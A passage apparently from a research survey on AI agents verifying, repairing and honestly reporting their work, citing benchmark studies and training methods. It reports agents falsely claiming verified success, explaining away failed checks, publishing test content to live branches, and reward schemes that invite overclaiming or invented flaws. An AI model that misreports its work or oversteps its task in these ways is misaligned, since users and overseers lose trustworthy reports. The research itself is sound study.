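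A second reader helps if the agent's reading was unusual. They would probably notice if an agent had put an error message on the settings page when the developer asked for it in a card. But if the agent made the most natural assumption, a second reader will probably make it too. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, a problem about matching kidney donors with patients didn't specify how to record a pair that takes part in no exchange. All three models listed such a pair as matched with itself, and the evaluator rejected all three, so their agreement was not evidence that they had guessed the convention.

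Some reviewers also have instructions that prevent them from catching such a mistake. *VeriCUA*, the checker that judged the video-recording task, turns a request into conditions for the final state, and its prompt forbids it to add conventions that the request doesn't mention. *SCOUT* (2026) tells its judge that a value or scope the instruction leaves open "pins down nothing to check", so the agent can't fail on it. These rules sensibly stop a reviewer from rejecting good work over invented requirements, but they also mean that an invoice file for either quarter could pass.

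A reviewer has a better chance if it can look for the missing fact. In an example from *ACCORD* (2026), Christopher has asked for film recommendations, and the agent has to reply to him "as per their request". The checker marks that phrase as something to confirm and reads Christopher's original message to see what he wanted. For the invoices, a reviewer could look up the start of the financial year in the accounting software or see which months an earlier quarterly report covered. This works only if the company has recorded the fact somewhere the reviewer can read, and the reviewer realises that "last quarter" needs looking up.

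### Reconstructing the request from the result

In another approach, a model sees what the agent did but not the request, and writes down the request that the work would have satisfied. The scaffold then compares this with the real request. A difference suggests that the agent solved the wrong problem.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) applies this to question answering with a method called Trace Inversion. One step reconstructs the most likely question from the model's reasoning alone. If it differs too much from the real question, the system declines to answer. The paper reports that, in tests with four models on nine sets of questions, Trace Inversion made better decisions about when to decline than competing methods in 33 of 36 comparisons. None of these tests involved an agent changing files or records.

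The method should be good at catching departures from the wording of the request. In the settings-page case, the reconstruction would mention the settings page where the real request mentions a card. If an agent dropped two of nine constraints, the reconstruction would probably have only seven.

This method is less promising for the invoices. From the dates in the query, a model would reconstruct "get all invoices from April to June 2026". If it assumes calendar quarters, it will then conclude that this matches "get last quarter's invoices". The clerk would see the difference at once, so showing the reconstruction to the user may be more useful than having another model compare it with the request.

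The model that reconstructs the request should not see the original. *AgentBrew* (2026) infers from an agent's tool calls which task it completed, in order to label training examples correctly. Its prompt gives the model the original task and requests the smallest edit that makes the task match the agent's actions. That suits labeling but could fail badly as a check. If the agent misread "last quarter", the model might leave those words unchanged, and the two versions would match despite the error.

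Mathematics allows a more direct backward check. *BiVerify* (2026) tests a proposed answer against the conditions in the problem, using software for algebra and logic where it can. This works because a well-written maths problem contains all the conditions the answer has to meet, whereas the clerk's request is missing the one that matters.

### Asking the user

If the agent asked, the clerk could settle the matter in a few seconds. Misread requests were among the most common complaints in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. But some of those requests may have been clear, so the complaints don't show how often agents needed to ask a question or how often they did.

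To measure that, researchers need requests that are known to lack information and a user who can supply it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes such a test. Each generated task has a label showing whether information is missing. A scripted user supplies the missing information once, confirms proposals, and otherwise ends the conversation. The user's replies follow fixed rules, so two models that ask the same question get the same answer. A full measurement would also count needless questions, since an agent that asked about everything would never overlook missing information but would be tiresome to work with.

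Noticing the gap is the harder part. "Last quarter" doesn't look incomplete to an agent that has only calendar quarters in mind, so telling it to ask when unsure won't help. The agent can instead search its finished work for choices it made itself. The dates 1 April and 30 June appear in the query, but not in the request or any company record the agent read. They are therefore assumptions, and the agent can list them without first doubting them.

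Most of these assumptions won't be worth asking about, and the agent can test some of them itself. If it can think of a second reading, it can run the query under both readings and compare the results. At a company whose financial year starts in January, the two files would be identical and the agent wouldn't need to ask. Here they differ by all of April's and July's invoices, which is enough to justify interrupting the clerk.

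The wording of the question also matters, because someone who hasn't opened the file may still quickly say yes to "Is this the right file?" They would have to think about the dates to answer "Does last quarter mean April to June or May to July?" The agent could ask this after doing the work if it can regenerate the file in a minute. If the task were to send a payment reminder for every unpaid invoice from last quarter, it would have to ask before sending the first one.

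## How many errors checking catches and how many are repaired

The example of repeated checks used an invented value of 60% for the share of ordinary errors that one check catches. Luo and colleagues measured a similar rate in ten real agents. On average, the first round of checks exposed an error in 61.43% of wrong results, and the agents then repaired about half of those.

### Replaying the first candidate

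The final state of an agent's work doesn't show whether an earlier check was correct, because the agent may have changed the work since. Luo and colleagues therefore reconstructed what each agent had been checking.

They ran ten models three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of jobs that agents carry out from a command line. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Three language models then judged each trajectory without seeing the benchmark's result. One of them, GLM-5.2, was also among the ten tested. The judges marked the tool call that completed the candidate solution and noted whether the agent checked the solution afterwards. They also noted what the first round of checks found, up to the agent's first repair. The agents produced a candidate in 96% of runs.

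For each checked candidate, the researchers started a fresh copy of the task's environment, repeated the agent's recorded actions up to the marked call, and ran the benchmark's evaluator. In the Coq example, the replay stops just after the agent writes its first full proof, and the proof fails the evaluation. Of 2,549 attempted replays, 2,498 produced a valid verdict.

The table compares those verdicts with what the agents' own checks found. A pass means that the checks finished and exposed no error.

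| Measure | Average | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Checks with a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
| Wrong candidates in which checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Right candidates that passed | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Passed candidates that were right | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
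| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |
| Candidates that were right | 31.93% | 12.02–49.24% |
| Final results that were right | 57.34% | 26.60–78.65% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the agents' first complete candidate and their final result. The gains for individual models ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

The four most accurate models (GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) exposed errors in 49% to 58% of their wrong candidates, compared with 63% to 72% for the six Qwen models. Stronger models probably make fewer of the errors that appear the first time a program runs, so their remaining errors are subtler. But the four models fixed far more of the errors they detected, 68% to 76% compared with 24% to 55% for the Qwen models.

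Repair rates and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every successful repair adds a solved task. A model that is good at fixing errors is also likely to be good at the tasks in general.

### Bayes' rule and a passed check

Only about half of the candidates that passed were right, although the checks passed 90% of right candidates and caught most of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule explains why. Let a be the share of candidates that are right, p the chance that a right candidate passes, and q the chance that a wrong one passes. The chance that a passed candidate is right is

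ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

The effect is easier to see in odds, the number of right candidates for each wrong one. A pass multiplies the odds by p/q, which is about 2.3 at the average values of p (0.90) and q (about 0.39). If 31% of candidates are right, a pass raises the odds from 0.45 to about 1.05, a probability of 51%.

By this measure, Qwen3.5-9B's checks were more informative than GPT-5.5's. A pass multiplied the odds that a candidate was right by about 3.1 for Qwen3.5-9B and 1.8 for GPT-5.5. But Qwen3.5-9B's first candidates were right only 12% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5, so candidates that passed were right 30% of the time for Qwen3.5-9B and 64% for GPT-5.5. A developer who reads "all checks passed" therefore needs to know roughly how often the agent succeeds at this kind of task, as well as how good its checks are.

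The average agent's checks would have to catch about 95% of wrong candidates for a candidate that passes to be 90% likely to be right. With the current checks, about 79% of candidates would have to be right before checking to reach the same 90%.

The high accuracy of error signals also depends on how many candidates are wrong. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are right and the checks work as well as they did here. The checks would catch about 6 of the 10 wrong candidates but might raise as many as 9 false alarms, so most error signals could be mistaken. About 95% of passes would be correct. On easy tasks, an agent should probably trust a pass more than it would on TerminalBench, and examine an error signal more carefully before rewriting anything.

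### From 100 candidates to 100 reports

The average detection and pass rates imply, by Bayes' rule, that about 31 of every 100 candidates are right, which is close to the 31.93% that Luo and colleagues measured. About 28 of those 31 pass the checks. The checks catch about 42 of the 69 wrong candidates and miss 27. The agents repair about 21 of the 42, and the other 21 still have a fault that a check exposed.

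| What the agents do | False reports per 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Report every first candidate as done | 69 |
| Check, repair what they can, and report every run as done | 48 |
| Do the same, but disclose exposed faults that they couldn't repair | 27 |

In this example, disclosure prevents as many false reports as repair does, and the agent doesn't have to solve anything more to achieve it.

The numbers are only an illustration. Averages over ten models don't combine exactly, and the example assumes that no agent broke a correct candidate or ran a second round of checks. An agent may test again after a candidate passes the first round and find the error then.

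Agents seem to have fixed errors that the first round missed quite often. In the example, 52 of 100 results end up right, but the measured average was 57. The gap is largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which rose from 40.61% to 77.15%. Repairs of errors caught in the first round account for only about 20 points of that rise, so most of the other 17 points probably came from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later. The example's figure of 27 missed errors is therefore probably too high. At the measured final accuracy, agents that reported every run as done would make about 43 false reports per 100, not 48.

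### What counted as a candidate and a check

The judges treated the earliest complete attempt as the candidate, even if the agent regarded it as a draft. They also counted the first run of a finished program as a check. Some of what the study calls verification is therefore the ordinary cycle of writing code, running it and fixing what breaks. This helps explain why the candidates' accuracy was low and the rate of checking was very high.

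The judges also counted narrow checks. If an agent only listed the files in a folder and the required file was there, they recorded a pass, even if nobody had looked inside the file. A developer probably wouldn't take such a pass to show that the whole task was done. The average of 51.52% includes both these passes and passes from thorough tests.

The judges recorded an exposed error whenever a command's output plainly contradicted the task, even if the agent initially overlooked it. The 61.43% is therefore the share of wrong candidates for which such output appeared, and agents may have noticed errors in fewer of them. An agent can't disclose an error it hasn't noticed, so the last row of the example is optimistic.

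The judges also made mistakes. Luo and colleagues compared the judges' labels with human-corrected ones on 20 trajectories and found that each judge was right 77% to 87% of the time. A majority vote should be more accurate than a single judge, but 20 trajectories is a small sample. The comparison covered whether a candidate existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check found. It apparently did not cover exactly when the candidate was complete, on which all three judges agreed in 74% of trajectories.

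If the judges marked that point too early, the evaluator would fail unfinished work, and the agent's next ordinary step would look like a repair. Such errors would make the candidates seem worse than they were and exaggerate the gain from checking. A smaller problem understates the gain. The initial accuracy appears to cover only replayed candidates, while the final accuracy covers every run, including those that never produced a candidate.

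### How much the scaffold affects checking

All ten models worked in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that gives the agent a terminal and asks for an analysis, a plan and a set of commands at each turn. Its base prompt does not tell the model to test its work before finishing. Luo and colleagues take the 99.53% as evidence that models check without being told to. This is plausible for terminal work, where a check may take a single command. They accept that another scaffold could change how often and how agents check.

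How often agents check also depends on what is counted. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, looked at each turn in which a coding agent edited files. Agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of those turns with a recognised checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. An agent that edits files in ten turns and then runs one test would score 10% by this count, but Luo and colleagues would count it as having checked its candidate.

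The scaffold openJiuwen, tested in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), asks the agent to recheck every requirement before it finishes. With the model Kimi K3, this request appeared in 54 of 63 difficult command-line tasks. The request led to extra testing, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the six pairs of runs in which the researchers closely compared openJiuwen with another scaffold.

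Kimi failed 45 of the 63 tasks and ended 35 of the failures with a final report. In all 35 reports, it claimed to have verified every requirement. If it made the same claim in its 18 successful runs, about two-thirds of all such claims were false. In three of the failed runs, the agent's own check had revealed a discrepancy, but the agent attributed it to something else, such as a fault in its test. Each time, the evaluator failed the work on that point.

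In one failed task, the agent had to design a game console whose simulated video output matched a reference exactly. It had no reference images, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the design's output with the model's. It repaired several real faults until few differences remained. Then it compared frame 40 from the design with frame 60 from its model, found no difference, and took this as proof of a perfect match. When the scaffold asked for a recheck, the agent used the same comparison for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match. The evaluator found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. With a different scaffold, the same AI model removed the remaining fault and passed.

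Li and colleagues argue that a reminder is unlikely to help if the agent looks at the same evidence again. They ran each task once per scaffold and read only a few pairs closely, so they could have missed a modest benefit from the reminder.

### Rejecting results after the run

The most direct way to measure the benefit of checking is to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a check, and count the false reports. Few experiments do this. Most measure how many tasks the agents solve, and that number can rise even if the agents still report success on the tasks they fail.

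In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested six models, several of them small, on 16 retail tasks from the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. In one arm, the scaffold added a check at the end of each run. A new call to the same model read up to eight of the last messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could reject the result as incomplete. The checker had no access to the database and couldn't send the work back for repair.

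The agents got 92 of these 229 runs right and 137 wrong. The check rejected 83 of the wrong results and 16 of the right ones. The share of all runs in which the system accepted a wrong result fell from 57.2% to 21.0%. Both percentages cover the same runs, before and after rejection, because the check came after the work was finished. In the arm with no check, the system accepted wrong results in 58.3% of runs.

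Of the roughly 124 results that the check accepted, 48 (39%) were wrong. In a smaller trial with airline tasks, the check again rejected 61% of the wrong results, but it also rejected 7 of the 17 right ones (41%). The check runs after the agent has acted, so rejecting a result cannot undo a wrong cancellation.

The drop in false reports may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Zhang, Xu and Chen counted any run that ended normally as a claim of completion, whatever the agent had said. A run in which the agent told the customer "I can't change this order" could therefore count, and a model reading that message could easily reject the run. The researchers don't report how many of the 83 rejected runs contained an actual claim of success. On the same benchmark, Advani's judges had to tell false successes from real ones and did little better than chance.

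In another arm of the same experiment, a scaffold evaluated the work and gave the agent a chance to repair it, but this had almost no effect. The system accepted wrong results in 57.0% of runs, compared with 58.3% without the procedure, and the agents got slightly fewer tasks right (36.2% against 37.9%). The procedure roughly doubled the cost of each run.

### Allowing "done" only with evidence

A scaffold can also prevent the agent from finishing until a check has passed. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a system that turns the user's goal into a series of steps, each with a test that a program can run. The system can report "done" only if every test along the way ran and passed. Otherwise, it keeps working or stops and reports that it is stuck.

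Deng compared this system, Autopilot, with two others on 70 programming tasks, running each system five times per task with each of three models. Autopilot falsely claimed success in 0.95% of its 1,050 runs. The rate was 8.10% for Reflexion, in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again. It was 25.05% for StateFlow, which also divides the work into steps but doesn't require a test to pass before claiming success.

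Nearly all of the difference in false claims between Autopilot and StateFlow came from 50 real software issues. On the other 20 tasks, StateFlow made about 10 false claims in 300 runs and Autopilot made about 5, based on the published totals. The three systems differ in many ways besides the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that the test caused the whole effect. A system that never reported success would score 0%, the best possible rate, so the rate means little without the number of tasks completed. Deng acknowledges that Autopilot gives up some completed work in exchange for fewer false claims.

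In an early trial on four easy tasks with a strong model, neither Autopilot nor an ordinary agent made a false claim. The ordinary agent reported success on all four tasks. Autopilot reported success on only two because the 15-minute limit expired before it ran its final tests on the others, although those programs were also correct. In another comparison, on seven tasks with two strong models, both systems solved every task, so there were no errors for the check to catch.

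Deng also proves that the system can't falsely report success if three assumptions hold. A test must never pass when its condition is false, the system must never skip a test, and the tests together must cover the whole goal. The last assumption is the weak one, since a model writes the tests. In one trial, the user asked for a file called hello.py and the model wrote tests for hellopy.py. The agent passed them and reported success.

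*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) tested the decision to stop on small database questions with planted faults. The first part used 288 snapshots of faulty or unfinished work. When the model checked itself, it approved 252 of them, as many as a rule that accepted any "done" signal. A critic that read the full record approved only 56, but it refused to approve 18 of 36 correct results. Liu's own method requires the agent to cite a tool result for each part of its answer, and a program checks the source and repeats the calculation. This method approved none of the faulty work and all 36 correct results.

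In the second part, agents started from unfinished work and could continue. With Liu's method, none of 66 runs stopped without enough evidence, compared with 40 of 66 under an existing stopping rule. The number of runs that ended with completed work rose only slightly, from 92 to 97 of 132, including runs that started from finished work. These are good results for a narrow kind of task. Most of the planted faults were ones the method was designed to catch, and somebody had to supply a correct list of what each answer must contain. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also old.

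Checking has had mixed effects on what agents report in other fields. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) describes an experiment with a security-testing agent, for which the researchers fixed the main measures in advance. A median of 47.1% of the agent's reported findings were genuine with a verification stage, compared with 35.3% without it. Even with verification, more than half of the reported findings in a typical run were false. A planned human review of whether findings were genuine was still pending.

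*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) found no detectable improvement in conclusions when the scaffold forced agents to check their work. All eight agents with mandatory checks recalculated their main results, while only one of the other eight did. But fifteen of the sixteen agents named the same material, so the experiment had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. The agents without mandatory checks did more exploratory work, such as trying to disprove their own claims, possibly because they spent less effort on checking.

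### What checking costs

A check that reads a few messages is cheap. The final check that Zhang, Xu and Chen tested added less than one cent per run. On tasks that changed records, it prevented about as many wrong acceptances as a much larger system with plans, memory and repair, which added about twelve times as much cost. Liu's method used about 4,650 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds of model time per run than the existing stopping rule.

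Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models and two benchmarks. They measured how many tasks the agents solved, not how often they falsely reported success. When the scaffold rejected the agent's first attempt to finish, accuracy rose by 2.1 to 6.2 percentage points on average, at 1.48 to 1.76 times the original cost. Adding a separate critic that used a cheaper model raised accuracy by 3.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.00 to 1.25 times the original cost, including the agent's revisions.

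Some of the additional checking did harm. An automated request to run checks before finishing lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy by 10.7 points on the terminal tasks and average accuracy by 0.5 points on the other benchmark. There were only 31 terminal tasks, each run three times, so a result for one model could easily be partly due to chance. But in one run, the check clearly caused the failure. Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by publishing sample content to the live branches, left the content there, and failed a task it had passed without the request.

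Research agents can use far more tokens on checking, because they have to reread a claim's sources to verify it. *PANINI-DR* (2026) compared such an agent with and without verification of its intermediate findings. With verification, accuracy rose by 16 points on one set of questions, and the agent processed 2.3 times as many prompt tokens. On a second set, accuracy rose by 10 points with 3.6 times as many tokens. On a third, the improvement was smaller and the agent processed about six times as many.

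The price of the model calls doesn't include the harm done by blocking correct work. In the retail experiment, the final check rejected 83 wrong results and 16 right ones, so it was worth using if blocking a right result did less than about five times as much harm as accepting a wrong one. In the airline experiment, it rejected 25 wrong results and 7 right ones, which lowered the limit to about 3.6 times. A shop that can review a blocked refund in a minute would easily stay under either limit, but an airline might not if the check blocked a passenger's new ticket for a flight about to leave.

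## Training models to check and repair their own work

A scaffold can force an agent to check its work, but it can't make the underlying model better at finding or fixing errors. Training might, although the obvious method of showing the model many wrong answers followed by their corrections works surprisingly badly.

### Why examples of corrections often fail

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested self-correction in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition maths problems. The model answered each problem, then was told that its solution might contain an error and asked to correct it. Before any training in self-correction, this second attempt lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

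The researchers built training examples from the model's own answers in two ways. STaR kept only the runs in which the model had corrected a wrong answer. Pair-SFT joined a wrong answer to a right answer to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself. The researchers also tried adding examples in which a right answer stayed right. The last two columns of the table are shares of all problems.

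| Training | First answer right | Right after review | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| STaR, with right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Pair-SFT, with right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

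Every STaR example began with a wrong answer, so the model never saw a right answer left unchanged, and after training it changed even more right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples of right answers left unchanged prevented most of these errors but also halved the number of wrong answers the model fixed. With Pair-SFT, after the same addition, the model's review neither corrected wrong answers nor made right ones wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change.

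The other fault is that the examples contain the errors the model made before training, and training changes which errors it makes. Suppose many of the billing agent's examples show it forgetting leap years. After training, it may handle leap years correctly the first time but still misread the rule for March, an error no example taught it to look for.

Kumar and colleagues found that during Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but much worse at correcting its own. In a similar test on code, a model trained this way repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs by another model, up from 47.3% before training. But reviewing its own programs lowered its accuracy from 56.1% to 54.3%.

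### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch because the model practises on the mistakes it currently makes, but it doesn't by itself prevent collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved but the difference between them didn't grow. On the training problems, a model can earn the same reward by correcting itself or by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it.

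SCoRe, the method in the table's last row, tries to make correction the more attractive option. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a right second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. It can therefore gain only by learning to improve on its usual first attempt. In the second stage, it earns rewards for both answers and a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

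r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

minus a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. With α = 2, for illustration, a corrected answer earns 3, two right answers earn 2, two wrong answers earn 0 and a spoiled answer costs 1. A correction earns more than being right twice, which could teach the model to start with a deliberate mistake. There is no sign of this on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

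The SCoRe paper reports that training improved the effect of review by 15.6 points, from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones. A developer could have avoided the original loss by not asking for a review. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% with no review, so SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher, or 13 problems out of 500.

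SCoRe improved repair more on code. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming problems and tested it on another, HumanEval. Reviewing its answers raised the trained model's accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Without the training, review raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7%. Most of the difference came from fixing more wrong programs, so the skill carried over to new problems of much the same kind. The researchers trained only a single round of review, and they scored the answers without measuring whether the model described them honestly.

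### Learning from a teacher that takes over

A smaller agent (the student) can also learn from a stronger one (the teacher), a process called distillation. Usually the teacher completes each task, and the student learns to imitate the whole trajectory. The student is therefore trained only on checks and repairs of the teacher's candidate solutions, which have different faults from its own.

Luo and colleagues found that agents repair only about half of the errors they detect. In their training method, the student makes the mistakes. It works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution, and then the teacher, GLM-5.2, takes over with the same history and environment. In the billing job, the student might write a date function that always gives February 28 days. The teacher would test a leap year, find the fault, fix it and test again.

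While collecting runs, the researchers give the teacher model a long extra instruction. The teacher must derive concrete conditions from the task, decide which ones already have good evidence, and run the most informative checks for the rest. It must not take an expected value from the code it is testing, and if a check fails, it must work out whether the work or the check is at fault. The researchers keep a run only if the final state passes the task's evaluator, and they delete the extra instruction before training.

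The student then learns from the teacher's part alone. The quantity that training minimises is

−Σ log P(teacher's action | task and everything before it)

where the sum covers only the actions after the handover. The student's earlier actions remain as context, so it learns how to respond to its own mistakes without learning to repeat them.

Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 examples each. For comparison, they trained the same models on complete teacher trajectories for the same tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

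| Student and benchmark | Untrained | Complete teacher runs | Teacher takes over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 36.3 |
| 27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| 35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| 27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5 | 64.1 | 72.7 |
| 35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7 | 53.5 | 70.0 |

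On the terminal tasks, which resemble the training tasks, the method raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 points over the untrained models and by 4.49 to 8.61 over ordinary distillation. SWE-bench Verified tests whether the gains carry over to a different kind of task and a different scaffold. There, ordinary distillation badly hurt performance, while the method lowered one model's score by 2.2 points and raised the other two by 2.2 and 4.3.

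Better checking explains only part of the improvement. The students' average success rate on the terminal tasks rose by 12.7 percentage points, with about 5.5 points coming from better first candidates and 7.2 from changes after the first candidate. They outscored students trained with ordinary distillation by 7.1 points, and the published averages imply that about 4 of those points came from better first candidates. The improvement in first candidates is odd, because the training applied only to the steps after a candidate exists. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify and repair may influence earlier decisions too.

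They also didn't report how many errors the trained students detected or what share of those the students repaired, so the gain after the first candidate could come from detecting more errors or from repairing a larger share of them.

A smaller experiment tested whether the mistakes need to be the student's own. The 9B model solved 33.3% of tasks after training on continuations of its own candidates, and 29.2% after training on continuations of the teacher's. Candidates from two other Qwen models gave results in between. These results fit the mismatch explanation, but the largest difference is about four tasks out of 89, and scores varied by several points between runs.

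The study didn't measure honest reporting, and its data may have been poorly suited to teaching it. Because the researchers discarded every failed run, the student was trained on many true reports of success but no example of a teacher giving up and reporting that the task was unfinished.

### Training a test writer and a repairer

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two separately trained copies of Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B. The first, the Test agent, reads a bug report and the faulty code and writes a test. The scaffold runs the test to check that it fails properly on the faulty code, then freezes it. The second, the Repair agent, writes a patch without seeing the test. If the patch fails, the Repair agent gets the test's output and can revise the patch up to five times. If the patch passes, the run ends and the patch is submitted.

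Before any training, this arrangement lowered the Repair agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 61.2% with no test feedback to 57.3% with tests from the untrained Test agent. A bad test can lead the agent to rewrite a correct patch. With tests from GPT-5.6 Sol, the solve rate was 65.3%.

The researchers first trained the Test agent to imitate 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model. They then used reinforcement learning, running each new test on the faulty code, on the developers' fix and on up to eight other patches already known to be right or wrong. A test earned nothing unless it failed on the faulty code and passed on the fix. If it did both, its reward depended on its balanced accuracy:

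½ × (share of right patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected)

The reward was 1 for perfect balanced accuracy, 0.5 for balanced accuracy of at least 0.8, and 0.2 for anything lower. A test that accepted three of four correct patches and rejected all four incorrect ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.875, so its reward would be 0.5.

Initially, 22.2% of issues had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Imitation raised that share to 39.6%. Doubling the number of examples to 10,000 didn't help further, but reinforcement learning raised the share to 62.2%. As with SCoRe, training on the model's own attempts seems to have been necessary.

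The Repair agent earned a higher reward for getting the patch right immediately. During training, it got feedback from one of the project developers' tests, which it couldn't see.

| Result of the final patch | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Invalid, or the agent edited tests | 0 |
| Fails the chosen test | 0.1 |
| Passes the chosen test but fails the full set | 0.2 |
| Passes everything after revision | 1.0 |
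| Passes everything at the first attempt | 1.5 |

With both agents trained, the system solved 72.6% of tasks, 11.4 points more than the untrained Repair agent solved without tests. Better first patches account for 7.1 of those points and revision with the new tests for 4.3. Removing the extra reward for immediate success lowered the share of correct first patches from 68.3% to 66.4% and the share of tasks solved from 72.6% to 71.4%.

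The 4.3-point gain depends on both the test detecting errors and the agent repairing them. Better tests clearly matter, because replacing the untrained Test agent's tests with the trained one's raised the trained Repair agent's result from 64.6% to 72.6%. Learning to use feedback seems to matter less, since a Repair agent trained without test feedback reached 70.3% with the trained Test agent's tests. Tao and colleagues point out that the full system uses extra computation, so a fresh attempt might have produced some of the same gain.

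The Test agent's ability to write tests carried over unevenly to other programming languages. After training only on Python, the agent produced a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for 66.7% of Rust issues and 58.3% of C++ issues, but only 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues. The researchers didn't test repair in those languages.

This experiment didn't cover honest reporting either. The scaffold uses a passed test as a signal to stop, not as proof that the patch is right, but nobody recorded what the agents would have told a user about the other 27.4% of tasks.

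### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

The training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, comes closest to teaching a model to report honestly on its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws.

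The researchers started by training the verifier. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward was 1 − |v − s|, where v was its score and s was the expert score. But it could get the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to rate whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

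Next they trained the prover, which writes a proof followed by a self-assessment with a score. Its reward, provided that it follows the required format, is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the analysis

The verifier scores both the proof and the quality of the prover's analysis. If the analysis always gets full marks, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof score | Prover's own score | Reward |
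| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that can't solve the problem gets a higher reward for reporting that it failed than for claiming success, but a correct proof still gets a much higher reward than either.

The incentive is weaker when the prover is unsure. Suppose its proof has a 60% chance of being completely right and is otherwise completely wrong. Claiming full marks earns an average of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 for the self-assessment, while claiming half marks earns 0.12 and claiming zero earns 0.096. The prover therefore does best by claiming a complete proof, though 40% of such claims would be false. A developer who wanted fewer false claims would have to penalise them more heavily than doubts about correct proofs.

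The trained model can use its self-assessment to improve its work. On 31 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, its proofs improved as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight, with the model stopping early if it gave its own proof full marks. Among 32 final proofs for each problem, those it rated highest were better than average, so it could detect some of its own errors. However, these proofs were graded by DeepSeek's verifier. Mathematicians graded the contest results, in which the model solved five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Those results came from a search that used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof.

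Shao and colleagues say the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs when it didn't fully solve a problem. That is the most relevant finding for completion reports, but they give no rate of false claims before or after training. They also don't compare the prover with one trained without the self-assessment reward, so the reward's effect on writing first proofs, finding faults and repairing them remains unclear.

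Some evidence suggests that other developers can reuse the method. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained from a different model, also with a reward from a meta-verifier. The system accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks, and it judged proofs better than GPT-5.5 did. But in mathematics, unlike in the billing job, the verifier has access to the whole result.

### Learning to satisfy the checker

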